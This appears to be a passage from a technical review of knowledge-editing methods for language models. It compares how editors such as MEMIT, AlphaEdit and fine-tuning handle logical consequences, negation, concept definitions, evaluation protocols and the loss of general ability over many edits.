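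Liu and colleagues adapted the example in the table from the original. It gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the Member of Parliament Nicholas Carminowe, while keeping his existing one, the singer Tyka Nelson. The last three columns show the percentages of correct answers that Park and colleagues report for 100 single edits about popular subjects.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
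|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Prince, as well as his existing sibling | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do? | Member of Parliament, singer | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe, Tyka Nelson | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
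| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Nicholas Carminowe, Tyka Nelson | 13.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Preservation | Who are Prince's siblings? | Still includes Tyka Nelson | 7.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Mattie Shaw | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

AlphaEdit and SUIT did about twice as well on compositionality I as on logical generalisation. This is the pattern the worked example predicts. For compositionality I, the model can start from Prince, retrieve the new sibling and then retrieve the sibling's profession, whereas for logical generalisation it has to start from Carminowe, whose key the edit wasn't designed to change.

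The zeros for compositionality II may have a similar cause. The question never names Prince, so the model has to identify him as the founder of Paisley Park Records before it can retrieve his siblings. Locate-then-edit methods change fairly early layers, which in Park and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B were layers 4 to 8 out of 32, counting from zero. If the model identifies Prince only in a later layer, the edited weights never receive his key. Park and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

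Three scores of exactly zero and four of exactly 100% suggest that the test used few questions or unusual scoring. MEMIT's 13.1% on aliases is also far below the 75.7% that *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, so the gap between MEMIT and the other two editors may be exaggerated. The logical generalisation scores are more trustworthy, because *ChainEdit* found almost the same figure for MEMIT, 18.6%. SUIT scores lower than AlphaEdit on other facts about the edited subject, so its better protection of neighbouring subjects doesn't extend to everything near an edit.

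### Answers that a model can copy from the edit

RippleEdits has the same weakness as MQuAKE-Remastered, to a lesser degree. Liu and colleagues found that 31.9% of its test questions had answers that appeared word for word in the edit. Among questions whose answers should change, the share was 46% (1,373 of 2,959). It was 100% for aliases and compositionality II, 55% for logical generalisation and 12% for compositionality I. Rewarding copying is only one of several flaws in how researchers score edits, but it can make a model that has learned to repeat a name look as if it has understood the edit's consequences.

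Liu and colleagues therefore scored the two groups separately, using Llama-3.2-1B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions that the edit should affect.

| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| New fact placed in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |
| Further training on the fact, all weights | 76.0 | 7.8 |
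| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |

Further training on the fact scores very well in the first column but slightly worse than no edit in the second. The model had learned to produce the new name but not to use the fact. Its accuracy also fell from 27.7% to 16.0% on questions whose answers should have stayed the same, counting only those whose answers didn't appear in the edit. MEMIT's low score in the first column suggests that many of its edits barely worked in this small model, so its score in the second column isn't a good test of what follows from a successful edit.

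PropMEND, Liu and colleagues' own method, builds on MEND, which trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to alter the gradient from a new fact before it changes the model's weights. MEND trains the hypernetwork on thousands of example edits, each of which should make the model answer a paraphrased question correctly without changing unrelated answers. PropMEND replaces the paraphrased questions with questions about the fact's consequences. At test time, it receives only the new fact.

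Scores in the second column can't be high, because a 1B model doesn't know many of the other facts it needs, such as who the new prime minister's siblings are. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second test from short stories about invented people and companies linked to things the model knows. One story says that a man was born in the United States and later lived in South Korea and China, and a question asks for the currency of the country where he was born. The model in this test, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, correctly answered 91% of the simple questions, such as what the currency of the United States is.

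Without the story, the model answered 8.0% of the two-step questions correctly. MEMIT raised this to 16.0% and further training on the story to 12.0%, while PropMEND reached 64.0%, about the same as putting the story in the prompt (63.1%). The model already had the background knowledge, so a lack of it can't explain why the other methods failed. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of PropMEND that edits fewer layers. It scored 56.7% when trained on consequences but 10.6% when trained on paraphrases, so nearly all the benefit came from training on the kind of question in the test.

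That benefit also depended on familiar material. PropMEND scored 34.7% on real-world subjects absent from its practice edits, 33.3% on relations absent from them and 17.7% when both were new. With the story in the prompt, the model still scored 51.9% when both were new. A hypernetwork with 3.4 billion parameters, trained on 30,000 practice edits, raised the score on familiar material to 98.5% but scored only 17.8% when both were new. The hypernetwork seems to have learned how to extend edits involving particular relations to their consequences, with only a little of that skill transferring to new relations.

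### Editing the consequences too

If consequences don't follow by themselves, a developer can work them out and edit them along with the original fact. ChainEdit automates this with logical rules. To find the rules, Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for chains of relations that often lead to the same result. This produced 3,120 candidates, and they used a language model to select the ones that generally hold. One rule is that the first lady of the United States is the president's spouse. When an edit changes the president, ChainEdit retrieves this rule, queries the model for the new president's spouse, and adds the new first lady to the batch of edits.

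On Llama-3-8B, this raised MEMIT's logical generalisation score from 18.6% to 58.7%, but the success rate for the edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. Dong and colleagues attribute that drop to MEMIT's problem with editing several facts about one subject. MEMIT-Merge, a variant designed for such batches, kept a success rate of 98.2% and scored 61.5% on logical generalisation.

The improvement was much smaller on questions with several steps, from 34.3% to 37.4% for MEMIT. To investigate why editors fail, Dong and colleagues changed the test in two ways. First, they kept only questions for which the model already knew the connecting facts. This barely changed the logical generalisation score of MEMIT-Merge without the rules, which went from 19.3% to 19.5%. Then they put the connecting fact in the prompt, which doubled the score on multi-step questions, from 33.2% to 68.4%, but raised logical generalisation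 only to 33.1%. The model often failed multi-step questions because it lacked a connecting fact in usable form, but on logical generalisation it mostly failed to draw the inference even when it had everything it needed.

ChainEdit supplies the consequences as further edits, so these results don't show that an edit spreads better through the weights on its own. The rules also came from a search aimed at the relations in RippleEdits, which probably made the test easier than one using arbitrary edits. A rule may have exceptions, and adding rules can multiply the number of edits needed.

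Some rules also allow more than one answer. If an edit makes two people siblings, the rule that siblings share a father could change either person's father. ChainEdit can represent both possibilities, but someone has to choose between them. Slocum and colleagues' altered law of gravity raised the same problem.

Huang and colleagues go further and plan the whole neighbourhood of an edit in advance. Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), uses logical rules to list related facts that should change and also lists nearby facts that should stay the same. It then chooses the new values together by minimising the sum of three terms:

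- The first is small when each new value gives the right answer.
- The second penalises large changes in value, especially for keys similar to those of facts that should stay the same.
- The third penalises very different values for similar keys, since these would require a large change to the matrix.

If the resulting values still don't produce the intended answers, JNO declines to make the edit. It did so for 3.7% of requests.

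With 839 edits to Llama-3-8B, JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalisation and 72.4% on other facts about the edited subject, compared with 63.1% and 58.7% for the best competing methods. Removing the second term cut the score on other facts about the subject to 56.1%, and removing the third cut logical generalisation to 61.2%, so each term seems to have its intended effect. A version that accepted every request still outscored SAKE, the strongest competitor in that comparison, on all five measures of consequences and preservation, so JNO's advantage doesn't depend on declining difficult edits.

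Every method in this comparison received the related facts as edits, so the scores can't be compared directly with those in Park and colleagues' table. AlphaEdit scored 60.5% on logical generalisation in this comparison and 21.0% in theirs. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the size of the gap suggests that supplying the consequences mattered more than the choice of editor. JNO improved on AlphaEdit by about 12 points, while ChainEdit's rules improved MEMIT by 40 points.

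### Ordinary fine-tuning as an editor

Specialised editors became popular partly because fine-tuning performed so badly in early comparisons. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that those comparisons used a poor training procedure. Researchers typically trained the model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next, so each edit overfitted and interfered with the earlier ones. Standard fine-tuning instead goes through the whole set of facts several times in small batches, and restoring this procedure greatly improved the results. The team also searched for a better choice of weights to train. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, outperformed the specialised editors by large margins, handled 100,000 edits and worked on models with up to 72 billion parameters.

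This is a strong argument against using a locate-then-edit method by default, particularly for large sets of corrections, but a weaker argument that fine-tuning makes the consequences of an edit follow. Dong and colleagues also tested LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. On Llama-3-8B, it learned every edited fact but scored only 23.7% on logical generalisation, five points more than MEMIT. When they added the consequences that ChainEdit derived to LoRA's training examples, the score rose to 65.7%.

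## Why do corrected models pass benchmark items and fail conceptual questions?

Corrected models often pass benchmark items because producing the trained words after a familiar cue is enough, and the usual scoring supplies some of those words. A conceptual question lacks that cue, and repeating the trained words doesn't answer it. Few experiments test whether a model can use a correction as well as reproduce it, and those that do use models of at most 8 billion parameters, but they suggest that reproducing a correction is poor evidence of being able to use it.

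### Credit for words the model didn't write

A model normally writes by autoregressive decoding. It picks a token, adds it to the text, and uses the longer text to pick the next one. Many editing papers instead evaluate edited models with teacher forcing. The evaluator gives the model the question and the correct answer, then records which token the model would pick at each position, given the correct tokens before it.

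Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and each name is one token. Left to itself, the edited model answers "Marie Curie". With teacher forcing, the result could look like this:

| Text the model receives | Token it picks | Correct token |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Marie | Wilhelm |
| The question, then "Wilhelm" | Conrad | Conrad |
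| The question, then "Wilhelm Conrad" | Röntgen | Röntgen |

Two of the three tokens match, so the edit scores 67% even though the answer is the wrong person. An unedited model could score the same if Röntgen's full name appeared often in its training data.

Researchers usually score CounterFact, a common benchmark of deliberately false edits, by a different rule. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would write neither. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking of editing methods. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), MEMIT ranked best on CounterFact by this rule and worst by two others.

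Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested how much the scoring method affects the measured success of edits. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited each model to correct its wrong answers. They made each edit separately on the original model and scored it in two ways. The usual protocol gives the model the bare question, supplies the correct preceding tokens as it predicts each token of the answer (teacher forcing), and reports the share of predicted tokens that match the correct answer. The realistic protocol puts task instructions before the question and lets the model write until it produces a stop signal, such as a full stop. Another model then judges the answer.

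Six editing methods, tested on three models, averaged 95.6% success on QAEdit under the usual protocol and 38.9% under the realistic one. Scores on two older benchmarks also fell, from about 96% to 43.8% on ZsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact, so harder questions can't explain most of this drop. The methods also differed far more under the realistic protocol. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, all six scored above 92% on QAEdit under the usual protocol, but their realistic scores ranged from 61.1% for FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, to 1.2% for GRACE.

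### Which parts of the protocol raise the scores

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the protocol at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 of the questions. The table orders their success rates so that each row keeps the changes from the rows above. WISE, like GRACE, adds new components to store the edits.

| Protocol | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
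| Usual | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| With task instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| With the model's own tokens in place of the correct ones | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| With a judge in place of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| With no cut at the length of the correct answer | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

For every method except GRACE, the largest drop comes in the last row. Yang and colleagues still call teacher forcing the most severe problem. Both can be true because teacher forcing scores exactly as many tokens as the correct answer contains, so it also hides anything the model would have written after that.

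The text the model wrote next was often bad. In one published example, it correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name over and over. In another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, it wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The repeated name is a useless answer, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the fact. The realistic scores therefore understate how many facts the edits stored, though a user would find those facts harder to get at than the usual scores suggest.

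Corrections also interfered with one another. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average realistic success rate was about 9%, and FT-M, which reached 40.5%, accounted for most of that average. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches, success on the first batch declined sharply as they added the later ones.

Some later researchers have accepted the criticism. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, for example, uses autoregressive decoding as one of its main measures. But better scoring of the same questions doesn't test understanding. On QAEdit, rewording the question lowered the average realistic score only from 38.9% to 35.1%, and Yang and colleagues deliberately left out questions that require reasoning from the new fact.

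### "Is" and "is not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested how nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, handle negation. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A model that has learned this shouldn't complete "Her mother tongue is not" with "English". The researchers made some edits with a positive statement ("is English") and others with a negative one ("is not English"), then tested each kind with both "is" and "is not". They made 2,000 edits per dataset, in batches of 100.

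The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the target word, here "English", after it was edited with MEMIT. Ideally, the second and fourth rows would be close to zero.

| Edited with | Tested with | Multi-CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| "is English" | "is not" | 69.4 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 6.2 |
| "is not English" | "is not" | 97.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 73.7 |
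| "is not English" | "is" | 81.5 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 43.6 |

The other eight methods gave similar results. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits use a shortcut: the subject's name triggers the target word, and the words in between have little effect. They compare this to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, such as a tiny change to a picture of a panda that makes the classifier label it a gibbon. An edit alters the weights rather than the input, but both are small changes chosen to produce a particular output, and an edit can do that without involving the meaning of the sentence.

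The way these methods work makes the shortcut likely. They take the key from the last token of the subject, "Darrieux". Because a language model processes text from left to right, its internal state at "Darrieux", and therefore the key, is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The negation can affect only the new value, which the method adjusts until "English" becomes probable after the edit sentence. An edit with "is not English" therefore pushes the model towards "English", and the method has no examples showing when that word would be wrong.

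The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. "English" was already a true and natural way to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", so an unedited model might often have given it too, and the tables contain no scores for unedited models to check this. The fourth row is stronger evidence, because a model that has learned that Darrieux spoke French has no obvious reason to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" unless the negative edit caused it.

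On Wiki-CounterFact, all nine methods applied to Llama-3 gave the target word after "is not" in less than 9% of cases, which doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine collapsed on all four datasets. They point out that ordinary edits also succeeded less often on Wiki-CounterFact, and suggest a trade-off between forcing the output and using the meaning. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why MEMIT succeeded on 77.5% of ordinary questions while rarely failing the negated ones.

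In a second test, the edited model had to judge whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true. The answer no longer contains the target word, so a link from "Darrieux" to "English" isn't enough to get it right. With MEMIT, Llama-3 called 64.6% of the Multi-CounterFact statements true and 32.8% of the MQuAKE ones. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 37.3% and 14.9%.

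These scores are far below the success rates for ordinary questions, but they should be compared with zero rather than 50%. Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model called true both before and after editing, so an edit that changed no verdicts would score zero. In nearly two thirds of the remaining Multi-CounterFact cases, Llama-3 changed its verdict from false to true. Many edits therefore affected more than the trained wording, unless they made the model more inclined to say "true" in general. The test can't rule that out because "true" was always the correct answer. With EMMET, a relative of MEMIT, Qwen gave the new answer to 38.2% of MQuAKE questions but called 74.1% of the statements true, which suggests such a bias.

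The developers of the nine methods do not seem to have published a reply to these results. The criticism applies most directly to locate-then-edit methods, because preference training and synthetic documents don't tie a correction to one token in this way.

### What happens when researchers edit a definition

A definition should affect many judgements at once, so it is a good test of conceptual use. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConceptEdit, a dataset of 452 concepts and 8,767 instances. One concept is "publisher", defined as a company that prints and distributes printed goods or electronic media, and one of its instances is Victoria University Press.

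Each edit replaces a concept's definition with that of another concept. For example, the model might learn to continue "The definition of publisher is" with "very tall building", the definition of a skyscraper. Wang and colleagues then asked the model whether instances it had accepted before the edit still belonged to the concept. Their Instance Change score measures how many it no longer accepts. The score is a net figure, so it is negative if more instances enter the category than leave it.

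The table gives their results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat when the new definition came from a distant part of the concept hierarchy.

| Method | Score on the trained prompt | Score on reworded prompts | Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 89.1 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 91.8 | 71.2 | 34.5 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 77.9 | 35.6 |
| New definition placed in the prompt | 88.7 | 87.9 | 2.2 |

Fine-tuning reproduced the new definition best but was the worst at changing what the model counted as an instance of the concept. Teacher forcing alone doesn't explain how well it reproduced the definition, because when the fine-tuned model wrote definitions freely, GPT-4 judged 366 to be closer to the new definition and only 71 closer to the old one. The model could state that a publisher is a very tall building and still classify Victoria University Press as a publisher.

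ROME and MEMIT changed about a third of the classifications, but this isn't necessarily evidence that the model applied the new definition. The Instance Change metric counts any switch from yes to no, so an edit that only damaged the model's knowledge of publishers would also raise the score. A better test would also check whether the model now classifies things that fit the new definition, such as the Empire State Building, as publishers. Even a correct edit wouldn't always score 100%, because some instances may fit both definitions, especially when the two concepts are closely related.

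Wang and colleagues used causal tracing to look for a cause. They added noise to the name of the concept or instance, then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back its original answer. For the concept "publisher", the link between an instance and its concept depended heavily on attention, which moves information between tokens, in roughly the first ten layers. ROME and MEMIT change feed-forward blocks instead. This difference might explain why an edit can change a concept's definition without changing which instances the model assigns to it, but the main analysis covers only one concept.

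In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) later made a series of ROME edits to LLaMA-2 using the same dataset. They conclude that ROME mostly changed the definitions and left the old instances in place. Their numbers support this only partly, because many of the definitions hadn't changed either. After 20 edits, efficacy was 49.2% and Instance Change was 25%, and after 100 edits they had fallen to 28.3% and 10%.

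The gap between efficacy and Instance Change was clearest with PRUNE, a method for limiting the distortion that builds up over many edits. After 20 edits, efficacy was 75.7%, while Instance Change stayed at 25%. After 200 edits, the two were nearly equal, at 35.8% and 32%, but some of the changed classifications may have come from general damage to the model.

These models date from 2023 and earlier, but ConceptEdit is still in use. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) includes it alongside ZsRE and CounterFact.

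### One corrected concept, five questions

Suppose a model's concept of a planet is outdated and includes any round body that orbits the Sun. A developer corrects the concept to match the definition astronomers adopted in 2006, which also requires a planet to have cleared the region around its orbit of objects of similar size. Five questions could test the correction.

| Kind of item | Question | Right answer | What it can reveal |
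|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | "The definition of a planet is" | The new definition | Whether the model can produce the trained words |
| Paraphrase | "What makes something a planet?" | The new definition in any wording | Whether those words depend on one exact prompt |
| Negation | "A planet is not" | Anything except the new definition | Whether the subject alone triggers the trained words |
| Classification | "A round body orbits the Sun among thousands of others of similar size. Is it a planet?" | No | Whether the new condition affects a judgement |
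| Explanation | "How could discovering other objects near a planet change its status?" | They may show that it hasn't cleared its orbit | Whether the model can apply the condition to a new situation |

The first two queries are benchmark-style and the last two are conceptual. Failing the negation item can reveal a shortcut, but passing it proves little, because almost any other ending is acceptable.

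The classification question describes an object without naming it. If it named Ceres, a round body in the asteroid belt, the model could answer correctly because its pretraining text calls Ceres a dwarf planet, or incorrectly because it separately remembers Ceres as a planet, even if it had learned the new definition. ConceptEdit's questions have this weakness because they name their instances. Since "Victoria University Press" and "publisher" have different keys, low Instance Change may be partly another case of an edit not carrying over to its logical consequences.

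A classification item also needs a counterpart with the opposite answer, such as a round body that has cleared its orbit. Otherwise, a model that always outputs "no" would pass. Explanations are the hardest to score, because a fluent restatement of the definition can look like an application of it. The judge should check for the step that links nearby objects to whether the body counts as a planet.

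### Never learned, not retrieved, or learned as a form of words?

A model may fail a conceptual question because it never learned the correction. In that case, it should also fail the recall item when it has to write the answer itself. Teacher forcing can hide this second failure, and so can averaging successful edits with failed ones. Failure to learn the correction could explain Ma and colleagues' results, since efficacy was often below 50%. It doesn't explain the results for the fine-tuned model in ConceptEdit, which wrote most of the new definitions itself but changed almost none of its classifications.

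Another possibility is that the model stored the correction but didn't retrieve it. GRACE is the clearest example, since it keeps edits in a separate store and returns one only when the input closely resembles the original question. When Yang and colleagues put task instructions before the question, GRACE's score fell from 99.8% to 41.2%, although the edit was still in the store.

In ConceptEdit, putting the correction in the prompt changed only about 2% to 4% of LLaMA-2's classifications, which suggests that retrieval isn't the only problem. This fits Dong and colleagues' earlier finding that most logical generalisation questions were still answered wrongly when the connecting fact was supplied. But the ConceptEdit result may have another explanation, because a model told that a publisher is a very tall building may treat the statement as a mistake and classify instances by the ordinary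 meaning. A true correction, such as the one about planets, would be a fairer test.

Results also vary between tests. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) reports that a method supplying edits through the prompt had an advantage on RelEdit, a 2025 benchmark of related conceptual and instance-level questions. The paper uses RelEdit and ConceptEdit to distinguish between installing a description, using it in judgements and revising related knowledge.

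The remaining explanation is that the model learned the correction as a particular wording. If so, it should succeed on recall and paraphrases, produce the trained words where they are wrong, and fail when the answer needs different words. The negation results fit the second prediction on three of the four datasets, and the true-or-false results partly fit the third. But the true-or-false results also show that many edits changed the model's judgement about the fact, so a learned link between two words can't fully explain the results, at least for Llama-3.

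An edit can also leave the old fact in place to compete with the new one. Xie and colleagues (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that edited models tend to return to their original knowledge when given carefully crafted prompts. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) makes the related criticism that scoring with a judge examines only the text, so it can't show whether the new knowledge replaced the old inside the model. A model that retains both facts could give the new definition of a planet when the question resembles the edit, but rely on the old one when asked to classify an object.

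The fine-tuned LLaMA-2 in ConceptEdit is the best evidence that a model can state a correction without using it, because it produced the new definitions but kept the old classifications. The negation tests are better at showing that a model relies on a shortcut, but they don't measure whether it can use the concept. None of these experiments asked one edited model all five kinds of question, so the share of conceptual failures due to each cause is still unknown.

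## What happens to the rest of the model's knowledge and abilities?

A single edit usually leaves the rest of a model nearly unchanged, but hundreds or thousands of separate edits can destroy its general abilities unless each new edit takes the earlier ones into account. The damage from preference training tends to be less obvious. The model still writes fluently, but it may become overconfident, or less accurate where raters preferred something other than accuracy.

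### How locality scores can mislead

To measure locality, researchers ask an edited model questions that the edit shouldn't affect. Suppose an edit moves Watts Humphrey from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a man called Mike also works at the Illinois institute. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, describe three common ways to score the question "Where does Mike work?":

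- Exact match requires the model's top choice at every position to be the next token of the dataset's answer.
- Token match uses teacher forcing and counts the share of those tokens that the model gets right.
- The contrastive score only requires the model to find the Illinois institute more probable than MIT.

All three rely on the dataset's answer, even if the model would have answered differently before the edit. The researchers asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, and GPT-5-nano judged that the model agreed with the dataset on only 33% of them. Even on those, exact match was 0.5%, because the model worded its answers differently. Token match was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest, so it barely distinguished facts the model knew from facts it didn't. As with Röntgen's name, the tokens the evaluator supplies can reveal the rest of the answer.

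The contrastive score has the opposite fault of being too lenient. An edited model that now places Mike at Harvard still passes if it assigns a higher probability to the Illinois institute than to MIT.

Liu and colleagues instead compare the edited model with the original. One of their measures is the share of questions for which both models have the same most probable next token. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 2,000 edits in a single batch. PMET is related to MEMIT, and RLEdit trains a second network to produce the edits.

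| Method | Multi-CounterFact: contrastive score | Multi-CounterFact: same first token | ZsRE: token match | ZsRE: same first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 89.3 | 100 | 38.6 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 87.2 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| PMET | 83.9 | 61.2 | 47.8 | 13.1 |
| RLEdit | 49.2 | 2.6 | 36.7 | 1.7 |

On the older scores, MEMIT and AlphaEdit look about equally safe, and on ZsRE both seem to improve the model's unrelated knowledge. The new measure shows much larger changes and distinguishes the two methods. It is also sensitive to the MEMIT setting that controls how strongly an edit preserves existing values. When the researchers weakened that setting by a factor of 10,000, the share of unchanged first tokens on Multi-CounterFact fell from 95.4% to 74.1%, while the contrastive score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%.

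However, a different first token doesn't always mean that the model has lost a fact. After the MEMIT edits, exact match on ZsRE rose from 0.2% to 5.1%, which suggests that the model more often began with the bare answer, as the edits had taught it to. Some of the measured change may therefore be in the form of the answers. The new measure detects change well but doesn't show how much of it is harmful.

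### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

In early editing studies, researchers usually made one edit, tested the model and restored the original before making the next. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) kept editing the same model, one CounterFact fact at a time, using GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion).

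At first, nearly every ROME edit succeeded, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at four standard language tests, such as judging whether a film review is positive. After 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample, it suddenly forgot almost all the edited facts, failed the language tests and stopped responding properly to new edits. With MEMIT, GPT-J lasted about 1,400 edits before collapsing, and it forgot roughly a third as many facts.

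*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tracked general abilities in GPT2-XL and two generations of LLaMA as the number of edits grew. It also proposed RECT, a defence that keeps only the largest changes from each edit.

In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the edited layer's weights moved slowly away from their original values, then jumped when the model collapsed. With the standard implementation of ROME, a single edit caused the jump, and that edit disabled the model even when the researchers made it first. Such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as ordinary ones. With MEMIT, the edit that triggered the collapse was harmless on its own, so the damage seems to have accumulated across edits.

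Newer evidence also suggests that one MEMIT edit does little general harm. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) made single edits to Gemma-2-2B and studied them with a transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks using more interpretable features. After each edit, they trained the transcoder further on Wikipedia text, planning to stop when predictions made through it were as good as they had been for the unedited model. In all 20 trials, it met this target at the first check, after 100 training steps. They conclude that a single edit leaves the model's average prediction loss on general text essentially unchanged.

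This evidence is indirect, because the check came after some training and measured predictions made through the transcoder. The contrast with multiple edits is still informative, because with more edits in one model the target was no longer immediately reachable, and training could run for about 16,600 steps before reaching its limit. A single edit did have a large local effect, making the transcoder much worse at accounting for the model's output on the edited prompt. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the transcoder did about as well as before.

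### Why repeated updates do more harm

Ma and colleagues, who introduced PRUNE, attribute the loss of ability to the edited matrix's condition number, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions.

A matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 10 and 1, so its condition number is 10. An edit that adds 0.1 (1% of the larger singular value) to the lower left entry changes the value for the key (1, 0) from (10, 0) to (10, 0.1). Getting the old value back would require changing the key to (1, −0.1), a change of 10%. If the larger singular value were 100, an edit 1% as large would require a 100% change to the key.

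Ma and colleagues prove a bound on how far a key may have to move for the edited matrix to return the original value, and this bound grows with the condition number. The keys of unrelated facts don't move to compensate for an edit, so the model retrieves distorted values for those facts.

In LLaMA-2-7B, the condition number rose quickly as edits accumulated with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. The rise came from the largest singular value, since the smallest hardly changed. The sum of MEMIT's updates to one matrix had a largest singular value of 7.5 after 10 edits, 23.4 after 100 and 935 after 200.

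This explanation is incomplete. In the two-by-two example, an edit of 0.1 requires the key to change by 10% whether the larger singular value is 10 or 100. So at least here, a rising condition number makes later edits more harmful only if those edits also get larger. The jump from 23.4 to 935 suggests that they do. In that case, the size of the updates may matter more than the condition number.

PRUNE reduces that size directly. It adds up the updates, finds the singular values of the total, and looks for any that exceed the largest one in the original matrix, σₘₐₓ. It replaces each of these with

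new value = σₘₐₓ + log(old value / σₘₐₓ)

The base of the logarithm sets how strong the restraint is. With a natural logarithm and a σₘₐₓ of 10, a singular value of 935 would shrink to about 14.5. Smaller singular values stay as they are. The method shrinks the very large ones on the reasoning that they mostly contain redundant information. For example, 100 edits that all taught the same fact would add up to an update 100 times as large as the one needed.

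After 100 ZsRE edits with MEMIT, LLaMA-2's scores on four tests of general ability had fallen almost to zero. With PRUNE, a remedy for this damage, the scores stayed close to the unedited model's. But PRUNE protected models edited with MEND for only about 20 edits.

The results on ConceptEdit, the dataset of edited definitions, are also only partly encouraging. After 200 ROME edits, LLaMA-2 scored 0% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 46.2% with PRUNE. The test has two possible answers, so a score of 0% almost certainly means the model had stopped giving either. But 46.2% is no better than guessing, so PRUNE kept the output usable without clearly preserving the ability. Open-domain question answering gives better evidence of preserved knowledge, with scores of 0% for ROME alone and 22.2% with PRUNE.

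### Taking earlier edits into account

Making many edits in a single batch does much less damage than making the same number in sequence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, tested up to 10,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they made the edits in sequence, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 edits, with sharp declines in editing success and general language ability. Batch editing, which calculates all the edits together, still worked at 10,000.

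They attribute the difference to how far the weights can drift in the worst case. MEMIT calculates each edit without accounting for earlier ones, so the drift can grow in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit and similar methods include the earlier keys in the matrix they invert, which makes each update smaller. If the size of the t-th update is roughly proportional to 1/t, the total grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is about 8.2 after 2,000 edits and 9.8 after 10,000. With batch editing, the limit on the drift doesn't grow.

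This puts the methods in the right order, but a total that grows so slowly doesn't readily explain AlphaEdit's sharp decline. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) suggests another reason. It finds that sequential editing mainly disturbs the part of the weights associated with general abilities, whereas AlphaEdit is designed to protect factual knowledge. In its experiments, AlphaEdit lasted longer than the other established methods but eventually collapsed too.

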